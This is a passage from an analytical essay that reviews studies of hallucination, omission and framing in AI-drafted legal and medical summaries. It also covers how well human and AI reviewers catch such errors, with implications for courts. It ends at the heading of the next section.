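Magesh and colleagues put a known set of questions to leading legal research products and checked every answer. These products, which search a database of real documents before answering, hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its source did not support it, so the rates include misstatements as well as invented cases.

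They ran the tests in 2024 and published in 2025, and the products have changed a great deal since. Their result is now useful mainly as proof that linking a tool to a real database does not remove confident errors. Goodman writes that there are no reliable accuracy statistics for legal AI because the material is confidential. A court that buys a research tool today therefore has to test it or take the seller's word.

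The closest thing to an official error rate for AI summaries of case files comes from the Home Office's asylum pilot. Its evaluation found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and staff removed these from the pilot. The figure does not separate false statements from missing references. It also might not include a summary that left out a claimant's account of being tortured, if every sentence in it was accurate and well referenced.

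### Omissions and false statements in medical notes

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note that the doctor signs. Nevada's tool does something similar with a hearing. Researchers can check a scribe's draft against a complete recording of the consultation.

The most recent large count is by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. The consultations included British ones between real clinicians and actors, American outpatient visits and 40 that the team wrote. Claude Opus 5 then checked every note twelve times and proposed 13,678 errors. It then dropped the less important ones, which left 5,898.

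Two AI models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, with instructions to reject it on any defensible ground. A third model settled the ties. Only 618 findings survived, but they appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. The share ranged from 21.3% for one scribe to 42.3% for another.

Some of the errors were alarming. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold the drug during a heart attack. Two of the scribes reported physical examinations in telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. Another note included the doctor's advice for gastroenteritis but left out the diagnosis.

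The scribes had no access to patient records, which in a real clinic might have supplied the names and dates they invented. The share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8% if invented names and dates are excluded.

Wrong statements made up 33.5% of the surviving findings, invented additions 29.3% and omissions only 23.1%. So confident errors outnumbered omissions by almost three to one. That is the reverse of what earlier audits found. Fox and colleagues cite three:

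- Biro and colleagues tested two scribes, and omissions were 54% of one product's errors and 83% of the other's.
- Anderson and colleagues tested five platforms on 14 simulated visits and put the share at 76.3%.
- Kernberg and colleagues gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4 and put it at 86.3%.

The scribes may have improved since then, but the counting method could explain the whole difference. Fox and colleagues repeated the review on a fifth of their notes, using the same models and evidence but a more lenient instruction. The share of proposed errors that survived review rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes contained a failure.

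A strict standard probably rejects omissions more readily than false statements. A reviewer can argue that a missing fact was unimportant or that doctors don't usually write it down, but an invented allergy is harder to excuse. Taylor and colleagues had physicians judge 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found an omission in 18%. When Fox and colleagues counted in the same way, they found one in 15.4% of notes, and the disagreement between the two studies nearly disappeared.

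Human checks suggest that the strict count is, if anything, too low. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. Both also reviewed 13 suspected errors that the AI reviewers had rejected, without knowing which ones those were, and judged all 13 genuine. As Fox and colleagues acknowledge, these results could also mean that clinicians asked to check a list of suspected errors tend to accept it.

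### How serious the errors are

A count that treats a missing smoking habit and an invented allergy as one error each says little about harm. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, also measured severity. They played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven scribes between August 2024 and January 2025, compared the notes with a transcript, and had four doctors rate every error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). An average of 4 or more counts as severe here:

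| Error | Share of all errors | Share of these rated severe | Severe errors per 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 83.8% | 5.3% | 44 |
| Misstatement | 8.3% | 17.6% | 15 |
| Fabrication | 7.8% | 18.8% | 15 |

A fabrication or misstatement was more than three times as likely as an omission to be severe, but omissions made up 60% of the severe errors because they were far more common. These findings support both sides of the argument about AI drafts. A doctor who knew that a note contained exactly one error should hope it was an omission. Across all her notes, though, she would prevent more harm by looking for omissions than for fabrications and misstatements if both searches took about the same effort, but the effort usually differs.

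Draper and colleagues compared the notes with a full transcript, which makes omissions easy to find but may inflate the count, since every summary leaves things out. The severity ratings partly correct for this, but they don't measure whether the omissions were slanted, because a consultation usually has no opposing sides.

Doctors who read AI summaries at work also complain mostly about what is missing. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected written comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries of real patients' charts. The comments mentioned missing information 46 times, hallucinated or erroneous information five times and bias once.

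These complaints are not a full count, since nobody searched the charts for every error. The tool also ran on an old model, the GPT-4 of March 2023, which could handle only about 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words) at a time. Twenty-seven comments were about this limit. Some facts were missing because the model never received the note that contained them. A newer model would fix those omissions, but not the ones where the model had the note and still left out something important. One summary did not mention that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes it covered.

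The one comment about bias concerned an omission. The summary left out a patient's severe premenstrual disorder, for which a doctor had changed her medication, and the physician who commented wondered whether the model tended to ignore women's symptoms. A single summary isn't enough to tell, but the comment shows how easily one study could count a gap as an omission and another could count it as bias.

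### How often people make the same errors

Human summaries have errors too, so an AI error rate means little without a human rate to compare it with. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven family doctors wrote 70 fictional patient records. GPT-4 and a different doctor each summarised every record in about 100 words, and three other doctors rated both summaries without being told who had written them.

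The raters pointed out 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors'. They thought GPT-4 was less likely to omit something important. But they slightly preferred the doctors' summaries overall, by 7.39 to 7.00 out of 10, possibly in part because GPT-4 included more. Raters agreed that a summary had no superfluous information in 91.9% of cases for the doctors and 40.5% for GPT-4. A writer who includes more will omit less, so a low omission rate is not always a sign of good judgement.

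About 90% of the time, the doctors correctly guessed who had written a summary, so their views on AI could have affected the ratings. The same seven doctors wrote the records, summarised them, rated the results and co-authored the study. GPT-4 wrote its summaries around the end of 2023, so it was already old when the results came out.

In a comparison by a company that sells AI scribes, Palm and colleagues found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of notes that physicians wrote for the same visits, according to Fox and colleagues. Physicians may make confident errors much more often than most people would guess, or the raters may have been strict and counted reasonable inferences as hallucinations. In either case, the 11-point difference is a better measure of what AI adds than the 31% figure.

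These findings don't apply directly to courts. The records in Shemtob's study took a doctor about seven minutes to read, while a trial record can run to thousands of pages. AI could have an advantage in long cases because, unlike people, it doesn't get tired. But Rodriguez's tool summarised the record in pieces and then wrote from the summaries, and it could lose information at each step.

### How often summaries change the tone

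Slant is harder to count, because a researcher first has to decide what an even-handed summary would look like. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, avoid this problem by measuring tone. An AI classifier labels the source as positive, negative or neutral and then does the same for the summary. If the labels differ, the summary has changed the framing:

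> framing-change rate = summaries whose label differs from the source's ÷ all summaries

Averaged over the models they tested, the rate was 26.42%. The sources were Amazon reviews and interviews from American news broadcasters.

An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gave 21.86%. The difference comes from two models added at a reviewer's request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B. Alessa and colleagues told the reviewer that these two changed the label in 45.9% and 41.9% of news interview summaries, while the four original models did so in 22% to 26%. Both are more recent than the original four, so newer models don't necessarily stay closer to the tone of the source. But two models are a small sample, and the others included GPT-3.5 and several small models that a court would be unlikely to use.

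Some of the measured changes in tone may be classifier errors. The classifier, GPT-4o-mini, matched the customer's star rating for 92% of a sample of 500 Amazon reviews. If it mislabels 8% of texts, and its errors on a source and on its summary are unrelated, about 15% of pairs would get different labels even if no summary had changed the tone. Three of the four original models scored between 14.5% and 16% on Amazon reviews, close to that figure.

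That calculation is probably too harsh. A source and its summary resemble each other, so the classifier will often make the same mistake on both, and the errors will cancel. Some customers also give five stars with a lukewarm review. Classifier error can't explain rates above 40% unless the classifier is much worse at news. Still, small differences between models on this measure don't mean much.

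One of the paper's reviewers objected that it did not compare the AI summaries with human ones, so nobody could tell whether 26% is high. Alessa and colleagues agreed that they had not settled this. They replied that AI systems write more summaries than people feasibly could, so the relevant question is whether the shifts are acceptable in an automated system. That makes sense for online shopping, but the comparison matters in a court, where a law clerk could write the summary.

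### What a change of tone did to buyers

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether a change of tone affects decisions. Seventy people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them and said whether they would buy the product. Those who read the summaries said yes in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. Summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

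The difference is 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase about 60% more likely, not 32% more likely as reported in the paper.

The effect is large partly because UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* used examples chosen for their extreme changes of framing. The originals were neutral or negative, and all the summaries were positive. Such shifts are much less common than the headline rate of 26%. In the paper's earlier version, which breaks the shifts down by type, each of the four models turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary only about 4% of the time.

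If each of those shifts raised purchases by 32 points and no other shift had any effect, AI summaries would raise purchases by about 1.3 points overall. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a badly slanted summary can change a decision, but it is poor evidence about the effect of an average summary. It also tested purchases of headphones and lamps by people who could not consult anything else.

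### Comparing the framing of AI and human summaries

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compares 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 AI models wrote of BBC articles with the summaries people wrote of the same articles. A summary counts as framed if it pushes the reader towards one interpretation, for example through loaded wording, blame or selective emphasis.

In one example, the human-written summary reports a study's finding that some South African burgers and sausages contained donkey, goat or water buffalo. The AI summary instead refers to a "growing scandal", and a fact-checker might approve either version.

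Three OpenAI models classified each summary as framed or unframed by vote. As a check, experts labelled 320 of the summaries. Their agreement with the AI vote was decent, at 0.616 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts saw framing in 77.8% of the summaries the models had classified as framed and 16.3% of those classified as unframed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these two percentages to correct the rates for all the other summaries.

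Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often framed more of their summaries than people did. People framed about 53% of their political news summaries, and nearly all of the larger models framed more. People framed only 31% of their health and science summaries, and many of the larger models exceeded that too. Small models often framed less than people, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey much interpretation.

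Models with extra training on this kind of summary framed less than the same models without it, by between 8 and 19 percentage points. This suggests that a court with enough good neutral summaries could reduce framing by training a model on them.

The human rates are a reason not to assume that people write neutrally. If professional writers frame half of their political stories, a law clerk's summary probably has some framing too. But a one-sentence news summary forces the writer to pick an angle, while a ten-page case memo has room for both sides. The models are also several generations old, so AI may now rank differently against people.

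### Do the shifts lean one way?

The earlier version of Alessa and colleagues' paper makes it possible to check whether changes of tone share a lean or scatter. Adding up its figures for every kind of shift gives the share of summaries that were more positive than the source and the share that were more negative:

| Model | News: more positive | News: more negative | Reviews: more positive | Reviews: more negative |
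|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 14.2% | 10.6% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.0% | 10.1% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 16.4% | 9.8% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

For most models, the shifts nearly cancel out. Phi-3-mini is the exception, mainly because it turned 21.2% of all the reviews from positive to neutral. Many of the other shifts also ended at neutral, so these models seem to tone down strong opinions at least as often as they add their own.

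Shifts in the strength of a claim are more consistent. In a 2025 study, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models tended to state findings more broadly than the researchers had, for example by turning a result about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in human ones, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

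This kind of slant made the supervisor's testimony sound firmer in the Reyes summary. A model that drops qualifications everywhere isn't biased toward employers, and it would make expert witnesses and hostile supervisors alike sound surer than they were. In a particular case, though, it helps the side whose evidence was more hesitant, because that evidence contained more qualifications to drop.

Other slants depend on who the text is about. In a 2025 study, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took the records of 617 people receiving adult social care in London, swapped only the gender in each, and compared AI models' summaries of the two versions. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly than women's and played down women's needs more often. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference.

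A council that used Gemma's summaries to decide who gets care could therefore give women less, even if no summary contained a false statement. Both models now have successors, and Rickman's results don't show how those behave. But the two models were released at about the same time and still differed on the same records, so a finding of slant in one AI system is weak evidence about another. In a third pattern, the slant depends on the type of decision rather than the person, as in the ChatGPT memos that favoured prosecution even when written for the defence.

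AI drafts seem to shift tone in no consistent direction, but they tend to make claims sound more certain, and whether they favour or disfavour a group depends on the model. Only the last two patterns could add up to an injustice over many cases, and a test that checked only whether summaries were positive or negative would miss both.

### Is tone a fair measure of slant in a legal dispute?

People read a product review mainly to learn whether something is good, so a summary that turns a complaint into praise has failed. In a legal dispute, a positive or negative label doesn't show which party the text favours, since "The warehouse acted reasonably" and "Reyes acted reasonably" are equally positive.

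A tone test can miss slant that comes from leaving facts out. The slanted summary of Reyes's appeal omits the phone call and the hospital admission, but it is a dry list of dates and events, like the neutral one, so a classifier might well give both the same label. If anything, the neutral version is more emotional, because it mentions a child's emergency.

The test can also raise false alarms. An asylum interview may be full of terror and grief, and the test could count an official summary that states every relevant fact in flat prose as a shift from negative to neutral. This change in tone might be a loss if the claimant's distress matters to whether she is believed, but it might also be appropriate in a good summary.

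Pastorino and Moosavi's definition of framing comes closer, since it includes selective emphasis and the assignment of blame. But they record only whether a summary has an angle, not which side it helps, and they don't measure whether the original article had the same angle. A fair measure for courts would have to look at what happens to each party's best facts, which takes more work than labelling tone.

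### Why the rates don't fit on one scale

It is tempting to line up the figures and conclude that AI slants a quarter of its drafts and makes errors in a third of them. But the percentages are shares of different things:

| Source | AI text tested | What the percentage is a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Answers from legal research tools, 2024 | Answers that were wrong or had a source that did not support them | 17–33% |
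| Home Office | Summaries of asylum interviews | Summaries that were inaccurate or lacked references | 9% |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes by three medical scribes, 2026 | Notes with at least one verified failure | 31.3% |
| Draper and colleagues | Notes by seven medical scribes, 2024–25 | Errors that were omissions | 83.8% |
| Alessa and colleagues | Summaries of reviews and news interviews | Summaries with a different tone label from the source | 26.42% |

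The 83.8% figure is the easiest to misread. It is the share of errors that were omissions, and it doesn't measure how many notes had one. A scribe that made a single error in a thousand notes would score 100% if that error was an omission. The first factor in the harm chain is the share of drafts that contain an error, so the 83.8% can't be used for it.

Note length also matters when comparing error rates. In the largest sentence-by-sentence study of AI notes, Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences. Fox and colleagues cite this rate, which looks tiny beside their own 31.3%. But according to Kahl and colleagues, the sentences came from 450 notes, or about 29 per note. If errors were spread randomly across sentences, about 35% of those notes would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, since errors tend to cluster in bad notes, but the two studies'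 results are much closer than they seem.

Asgari and colleagues also found that the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. That can't be compared directly with the 1.47% hallucination rate, which is a share of the sentences in the notes. Because a transcript is usually much longer than a note, omissions probably outnumbered hallucinations by more than the ratio of the two percentages, which is a little over two to one.

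By the same arithmetic, a draft ruling of 300 sentences would have about a 99% chance of containing at least one hallucination at a rate of 1.47% per sentence. Even at a tenth of that rate, more than a third of such drafts would contain at least one. For rulings of that length, the number of errors serious enough to affect the outcome of the case matters much more than the share of drafts with any error, which is no longer a useful way to compare tools.

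## What human and automated reviewers catch

The argument that slant does more harm depends on reviewers catching most confident errors but missing omissions and slant. So far, planted-error studies support the part about omissions for AI checkers but not for people. In the main experiment with human reviewers, physicians missed most of the confident errors and most of the omissions.

### Physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies

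Biro and colleagues, who also ran one of the audits of medical scribes, published the experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission.

Between 13 and 15 of the physicians mishandled each error, and they sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without edits, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous messages on average. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply containing an error.

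If the range for unedited drafts applies to each draft, seven to nine physicians sent each one unedited, and at least four others edited it but left the error in. A court that treats edits as proof of careful review could likewise miss errors that remain in edited drafts.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compare the two types of error in this experiment. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The assumption is right that reviewers miss most omissions, but these reviewers missed most false statements too. If that holds in courts, both errors get past review about equally often, and which does more harm depends on how often each occurs, how much it changes decisions and whether anyone corrects it later.

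Four erroneous drafts are a small sample. Neither type of error can have appeared in more than three of them, so one unusually obvious omission could have hidden a real difference. Even for a single draft, if 6 of 20 physicians catch the error, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 15% and 52%.

In the studies that Fox and colleagues collected, human reviewers caught from roughly a quarter to 92% of the errors. The rate varied with the task and with access to the original document, which Biro's physicians did not have. An appeals referee has the transcript but may not open it.

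A court referee can search for a fabricated case by name, but a physician who reads "take ibuprofen" has no similar search and must remember or look up that the patient has kidney trouble. This suggests that courts could do better than clinics at catching fabrications, if referees run the search.

Courts may be worse than physicians at catching omissions. A physician knows from training what a reply about chest pain should mention, so she has a rough checklist in mind before she reads the draft. The referee in the Reyes appeal knows that notice matters, and a good one will ask what evidence there is of it, but she can't know from training that this file contains a phone bill.

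### When experts follow a wrong suggestion

Reviewers miss errors partly because of automation bias. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. With each scan, they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

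| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these scans wrong. The drop from 82.3% to 45.5% somewhat overstates the effect of wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions probably raised the first figure. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The high error rate could also have made the radiologists more cautious. If so, a tool that is rarely wrong might mislead them more often when it does make a mistake.

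A wrong rating resembles a confident error, but Sánchez also describes an experiment on something closer to an omission. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The AI had given no false information about those cancers, so the missing prompts seem to have been enough to cause the drop.

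This study includes an unaided baseline, which is needed to estimate harm, but it is small, and the researchers deliberately filled the test with AI errors. Still, it is some of the best evidence that omitting a fact from a draft could make a reader less likely to notice that fact when it is in front of her.

Training does not seem to remove the problem. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course could consult a language model on six written cases. Those whose model's advice included deliberate errors in three cases reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

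Human advice can cause the same problem. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A judge might therefore follow a clerk's mistaken memo as readily as one from an AI.

None of these experiments used lawyers or judges. An experiment in which law students corrected a court assistant's mistakes comes closer. The rest of the legal evidence consists of real cases, such as those in which a fake citation got past several layers of lawyers. These cases show that legal reviewers miss errors, but not how often, because nobody counts the errors that reviewers fix.

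### A test for missing facts

A court short of time may use a second AI system to check the first one's draft. Companies that sell AI medical scribes already use a second model to read the transcript and the note and flag problems. Fox and colleagues tested whether such checkers, which they call judges, detect omissions.

The team needed notes with exactly one known fault. They could not use clinicians' notes as the standard, because an AI audit of 98 such notes found important discrepancies with the transcript in every one, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Some of the notes also left out a doctor's uncertainty. "I think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis, much as the slanted summary of Reyes's case made her supervisor sound surer than he was.

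The team built its own standard in four steps:

1. An AI model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing the note, and other models audited the list. In a test on consultations whose human authors had written down the facts, the method recovered 646 of 650.
2. Models repaired each note until it matched this fact sheet. The result was the clean version.
3. Models made a flawed copy with a single change. They removed a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered something in 202.
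4. A panel of models checked that the fact was really gone and that the note still read naturally.

In the last step, only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed. The others often failed because the note repeated the fact elsewhere. The team therefore kept a separate group of notes in which the main statement of a fact had been removed but the fact still appeared somewhere else.

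The eight checker designs covered every combination of three choices. A checker looked either for unsupported statements only or also for missing information. It either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers either asked it once or asked it eight times and combined the answers.

The main measure, paired discrimination, is how often a checker gives the flawed note a lower score than its clean twin:

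> paired discrimination = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + half the share of ties

One checker scored the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%. Counting each tie as half, that comes to 0.585, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip.

| Checker looked for | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
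| Unsupported statements | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Unsupported statements | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 |
| Unsupported statements | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 |
| Unsupported statements | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 |

The worst result on added or altered content (0.792) is well above the best result on omissions (0.634). These figures overstate how well the checkers would do in a real court, which has no error-free version of the same note for comparison. On single notes, the best of the scored designs flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the perfect ones. The yes/no checkers that looked for both faults flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about a third of the perfect ones.

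All eight designs used the same GPT model. When the team repeated two of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap remained (0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content, against 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions). But one of the Gemini checkers flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of only 2%, so the choice of model still matters.

### Why it helps to list the facts first

Fox and colleagues think omissions are hard to catch because they leave no text to examine. A checker can compare "allergic to aspirin" with the transcript, but when asked whether anything is missing, it has no specific claim to look up.

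The remedy is to split that question into many smaller ones. The checker first lists the facts in the transcript, then looks for each one in the note. For Reyes's appeal, it would check whether the draft mentions the policy, the March warning, the phone bill, and every other item on the fact sheet. It would find that the slanted summary omits the phone bill and the hospital form.

Giving a checker a list of facts helps it catch omissions, but requiring a separate verdict on each fact helps more. When the researchers gave an ordinary checker the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. When they asked for a verdict on every fact, it reached 0.786. The list accounted for about a third of the total improvement, and the separate verdicts accounted for the rest.

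A checker that averages its verdicts on individual facts can miss an omission even when the verdicts are good. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact in about 38 barely changes the total. The researchers got better results by flagging a note whenever a fact graded critical was absent. On a held-out set of notes, this rule caught 20.6% of the omissions, while a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate. A referee can make the same mistake by judging a draft thorough because it covers nine of Reyes's ten facts, when the missing one, the phone bill, is critical.

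This work produced two detectors. The first sends a model a single request, using a prompt that another AI program wrote by trial and error, and gives the model enough room to reason through the list. The second is a pipeline that lists the facts, grades their importance and checks them in separate steps.

| | Single request | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it caught | 36.9% | 24.6% |
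| Clean notes that it flagged | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| Critical omissions that it caught | 58.9% | 39.7% |
| Omissions caught when the note restated the fact elsewhere | 4 of 57 | 0 of 57 |
| Cost per note | $0.046 | $0.45 |
| What the reviewer receives | A score below 10 | The missing fact, its importance and a quotation |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts have an omission. At these rates, the single request would flag 37 of them along with 56 good drafts, and the pipeline would flag 25 along with 24 good ones. The pipeline finds fewer omissions, but a referee can check each of its flags in a minute because the flag identifies the missing fact, whereas the single request gives only a low score, so she has to reread the file.

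The pipeline is also poor at spotting invented content, because adding a false sentence doesn't remove any true fact from the note. A court that used it would need a second checker for confident errors.

Its success might seem circular, since the pipeline looks for omissions in much the way the researchers created them. To test this, they showed a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary checker disagreed, without saying which verdict came from which. The physician agreed with the pipeline every time. This is reassuring, but the sample was small and the physician was a co-author of the paper.

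Omissions were harder to detect in 261 real notes from commercial scribes. The single request flagged 85.1% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of those that an earlier review had cleared. The pipeline flagged 51.7% and 22.4%, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms may be genuine omissions that the earlier review missed. After the researchers reset the cut-off for the single request, it caught 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission, at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. A court would likewise have to set the cut-off using its own drafts.

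Both detectors did badly when the note mentioned the missing fact somewhere else. The omission is often minor in such cases, but not always. In 55 of 61 such pairs, the remaining mention was under a different heading. In a long draft ruling, the phone call might appear in the history of the appeal but not in the findings on notice, where it matters.

Even the better detector caught only a little over a third of the omissions, little better than Biro's physicians. A person and a checker could be used together, but the NHS experiment suggests that the person may become less attentive when the checker flags nothing. If a referee catches 30% of omissions alone, and her attention falls as much as the screening readers' did when prompts were missing, she would catch about 16% of the omissions the checker missed. With a checker that finds 37% of omissions, the two together would catch 47%, but with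 one that finds 8%, they would catch only 23%, which is worse than the referee alone.

### Answer keys with missing entries

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same gap on a very different task in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, a study of answer keys. They gave AI models lists of words that share a given meaning and asked the models to correct them. Some lists were complete, some had two wrong words added, and some had two correct words removed. The answers came from WordNet, a dictionary database.

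The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, caught 71% of the additions and 10% of the omissions. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family caught 86% and 15%. The largest, with 72 billion, also caught 86% of the additions. It caught 37.5% of the omissions, but partly by suggesting far more words. On lists with nothing missing, it suggested an average of 5.5 unnecessary words, compared with about one for the smaller models.

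The much stronger GPT-5.1 caught 94% of additions and 64% of omissions on a simpler task, where it could see all 15 candidate words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". But it also proposed adding words to 54% of the lists that were already complete. After Chen and colleagues subtracted such false alarms, its advantage over indiscriminate flagging was 30 percentage points for additions and 9 for omissions, and the 9-point advantage could be due to chance. On the dictionary task, it proposed adding words to complete lists more often than it found the missing words.

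These word lists are very different from a court file, and the three smaller models are old, but the logic behind the result carries over better. A reviewer who could tell perfectly whether any given fact belongs in the draft could remove every false sentence by checking them one at a time. But she could not know that the draft was complete unless she thought of any missing facts herself or got them from somewhere else, and thinking of them was the drafter's job.

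A review that mostly deletes claims makes a draft more accurate but not more complete. It can even add slant. If Reyes's account relies more on loosely sourced statements than the warehouse's does, a reviewer who deletes whatever she can't quickly verify will remove more of Reyes's account, even though each deletion is reasonable.

### Real sources, wrongly described

AI checkers are good at catching added or altered text when they are given the source, but much worse when the source is elsewhere. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent research papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involved mathematics, numbers, citations and general problems, and the researchers graded each one as subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle citation error slightly misquoted a value from another paper, a clear one credited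 a paper with a method it hadn't used, and a blatant one reversed the cited paper's conclusion.

Twelve AI reviewers then examined the papers. Nearly all caught more errors as severity rose, but detection rates varied widely by model. With the same one-sentence prompt on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10%.

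In the astrophysics papers, the systems had the most trouble with citation errors. The best system for numerical errors found 91.1% of them, but no system that could skip reading the cited papers found more than 26.7% of the citation errors. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, retrieves the cited papers whenever it can, and it found 46.7%. This advantage disappeared on the machine-learning papers, where several systems found between 53% and 60% of the citation errors, perhaps because the models had already been trained on that literature.

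A citation that misrepresents a real paper is like a draft decision that misstates the holding of a real case. The audit suggests that an AI checker could miss most such errors in an obscure area of law if it doesn't open the cases, and many even if it does. This also weakens the view that reviewers can be relied on to catch confident errors.

Zubeldia and colleagues planted only errors that a reviewer can locate at a particular point in the text, so their results don't extend to omissions. Their severity scale would still be useful for legal drafts, because a test made up entirely of serious errors, such as reversed holdings and missing alibis, would overstate any reviewer's ability.

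### Slant with nothing missing or false

None of these experiments planted slant in a draft that contained every relevant fact and no false ones. The closest is Taylor and colleagues' study of 356 AI-drafted notes, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, in which physicians recorded bias as a separate type of error. But the researchers did not plant any bias, so they couldn't tell how much bias the physicians missed.

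Slant of this kind should be harder to catch than an omission, because it can pass even a complete fact sheet. Compare two sentences about Reyes:

> Although her phone bill lists a four-minute call to the front desk before the shift, her supervisor did not think he had heard from her.

> Although her supervisor did not think he had heard from her, her phone bill lists a four-minute call to the front desk before the shift.

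Both versions contain the same two facts, so a check that each fact is present would pass both. But the first leaves the reader with the supervisor's doubt, and the second with the call. A ten-page draft that uses the first kind of wording every time favours the warehouse.

Some slant may be easier to find. When a draft turns "did not think" into "did not", a checker can compare the altered sentence with its source, which the AI checkers did well. Slant from order and emphasis may leave no altered sentence to compare. It is a reasonable but untested guess that reviewers would miss more of this second kind. Testing it would require planting both kinds in drafts and counting how many of each reviewers catch.

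Reviewers can miss at most 100% of slanted drafts, which limits how much more often slant can get through review than confident error. If reviewers also miss 65% to 75% of confident errors, as Biro's physicians did, a slanted draft is at most about one and a half times as likely to get through. But if a court looks up every citation and misses only 5% of fabrications, a slanted draft could be up to 20 times as likely to get through as an invented case. Much of slant's supposed advantage in escaping review therefore depends on whether the court does this easy check.

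## How framing changes the decisions of judges and jurors

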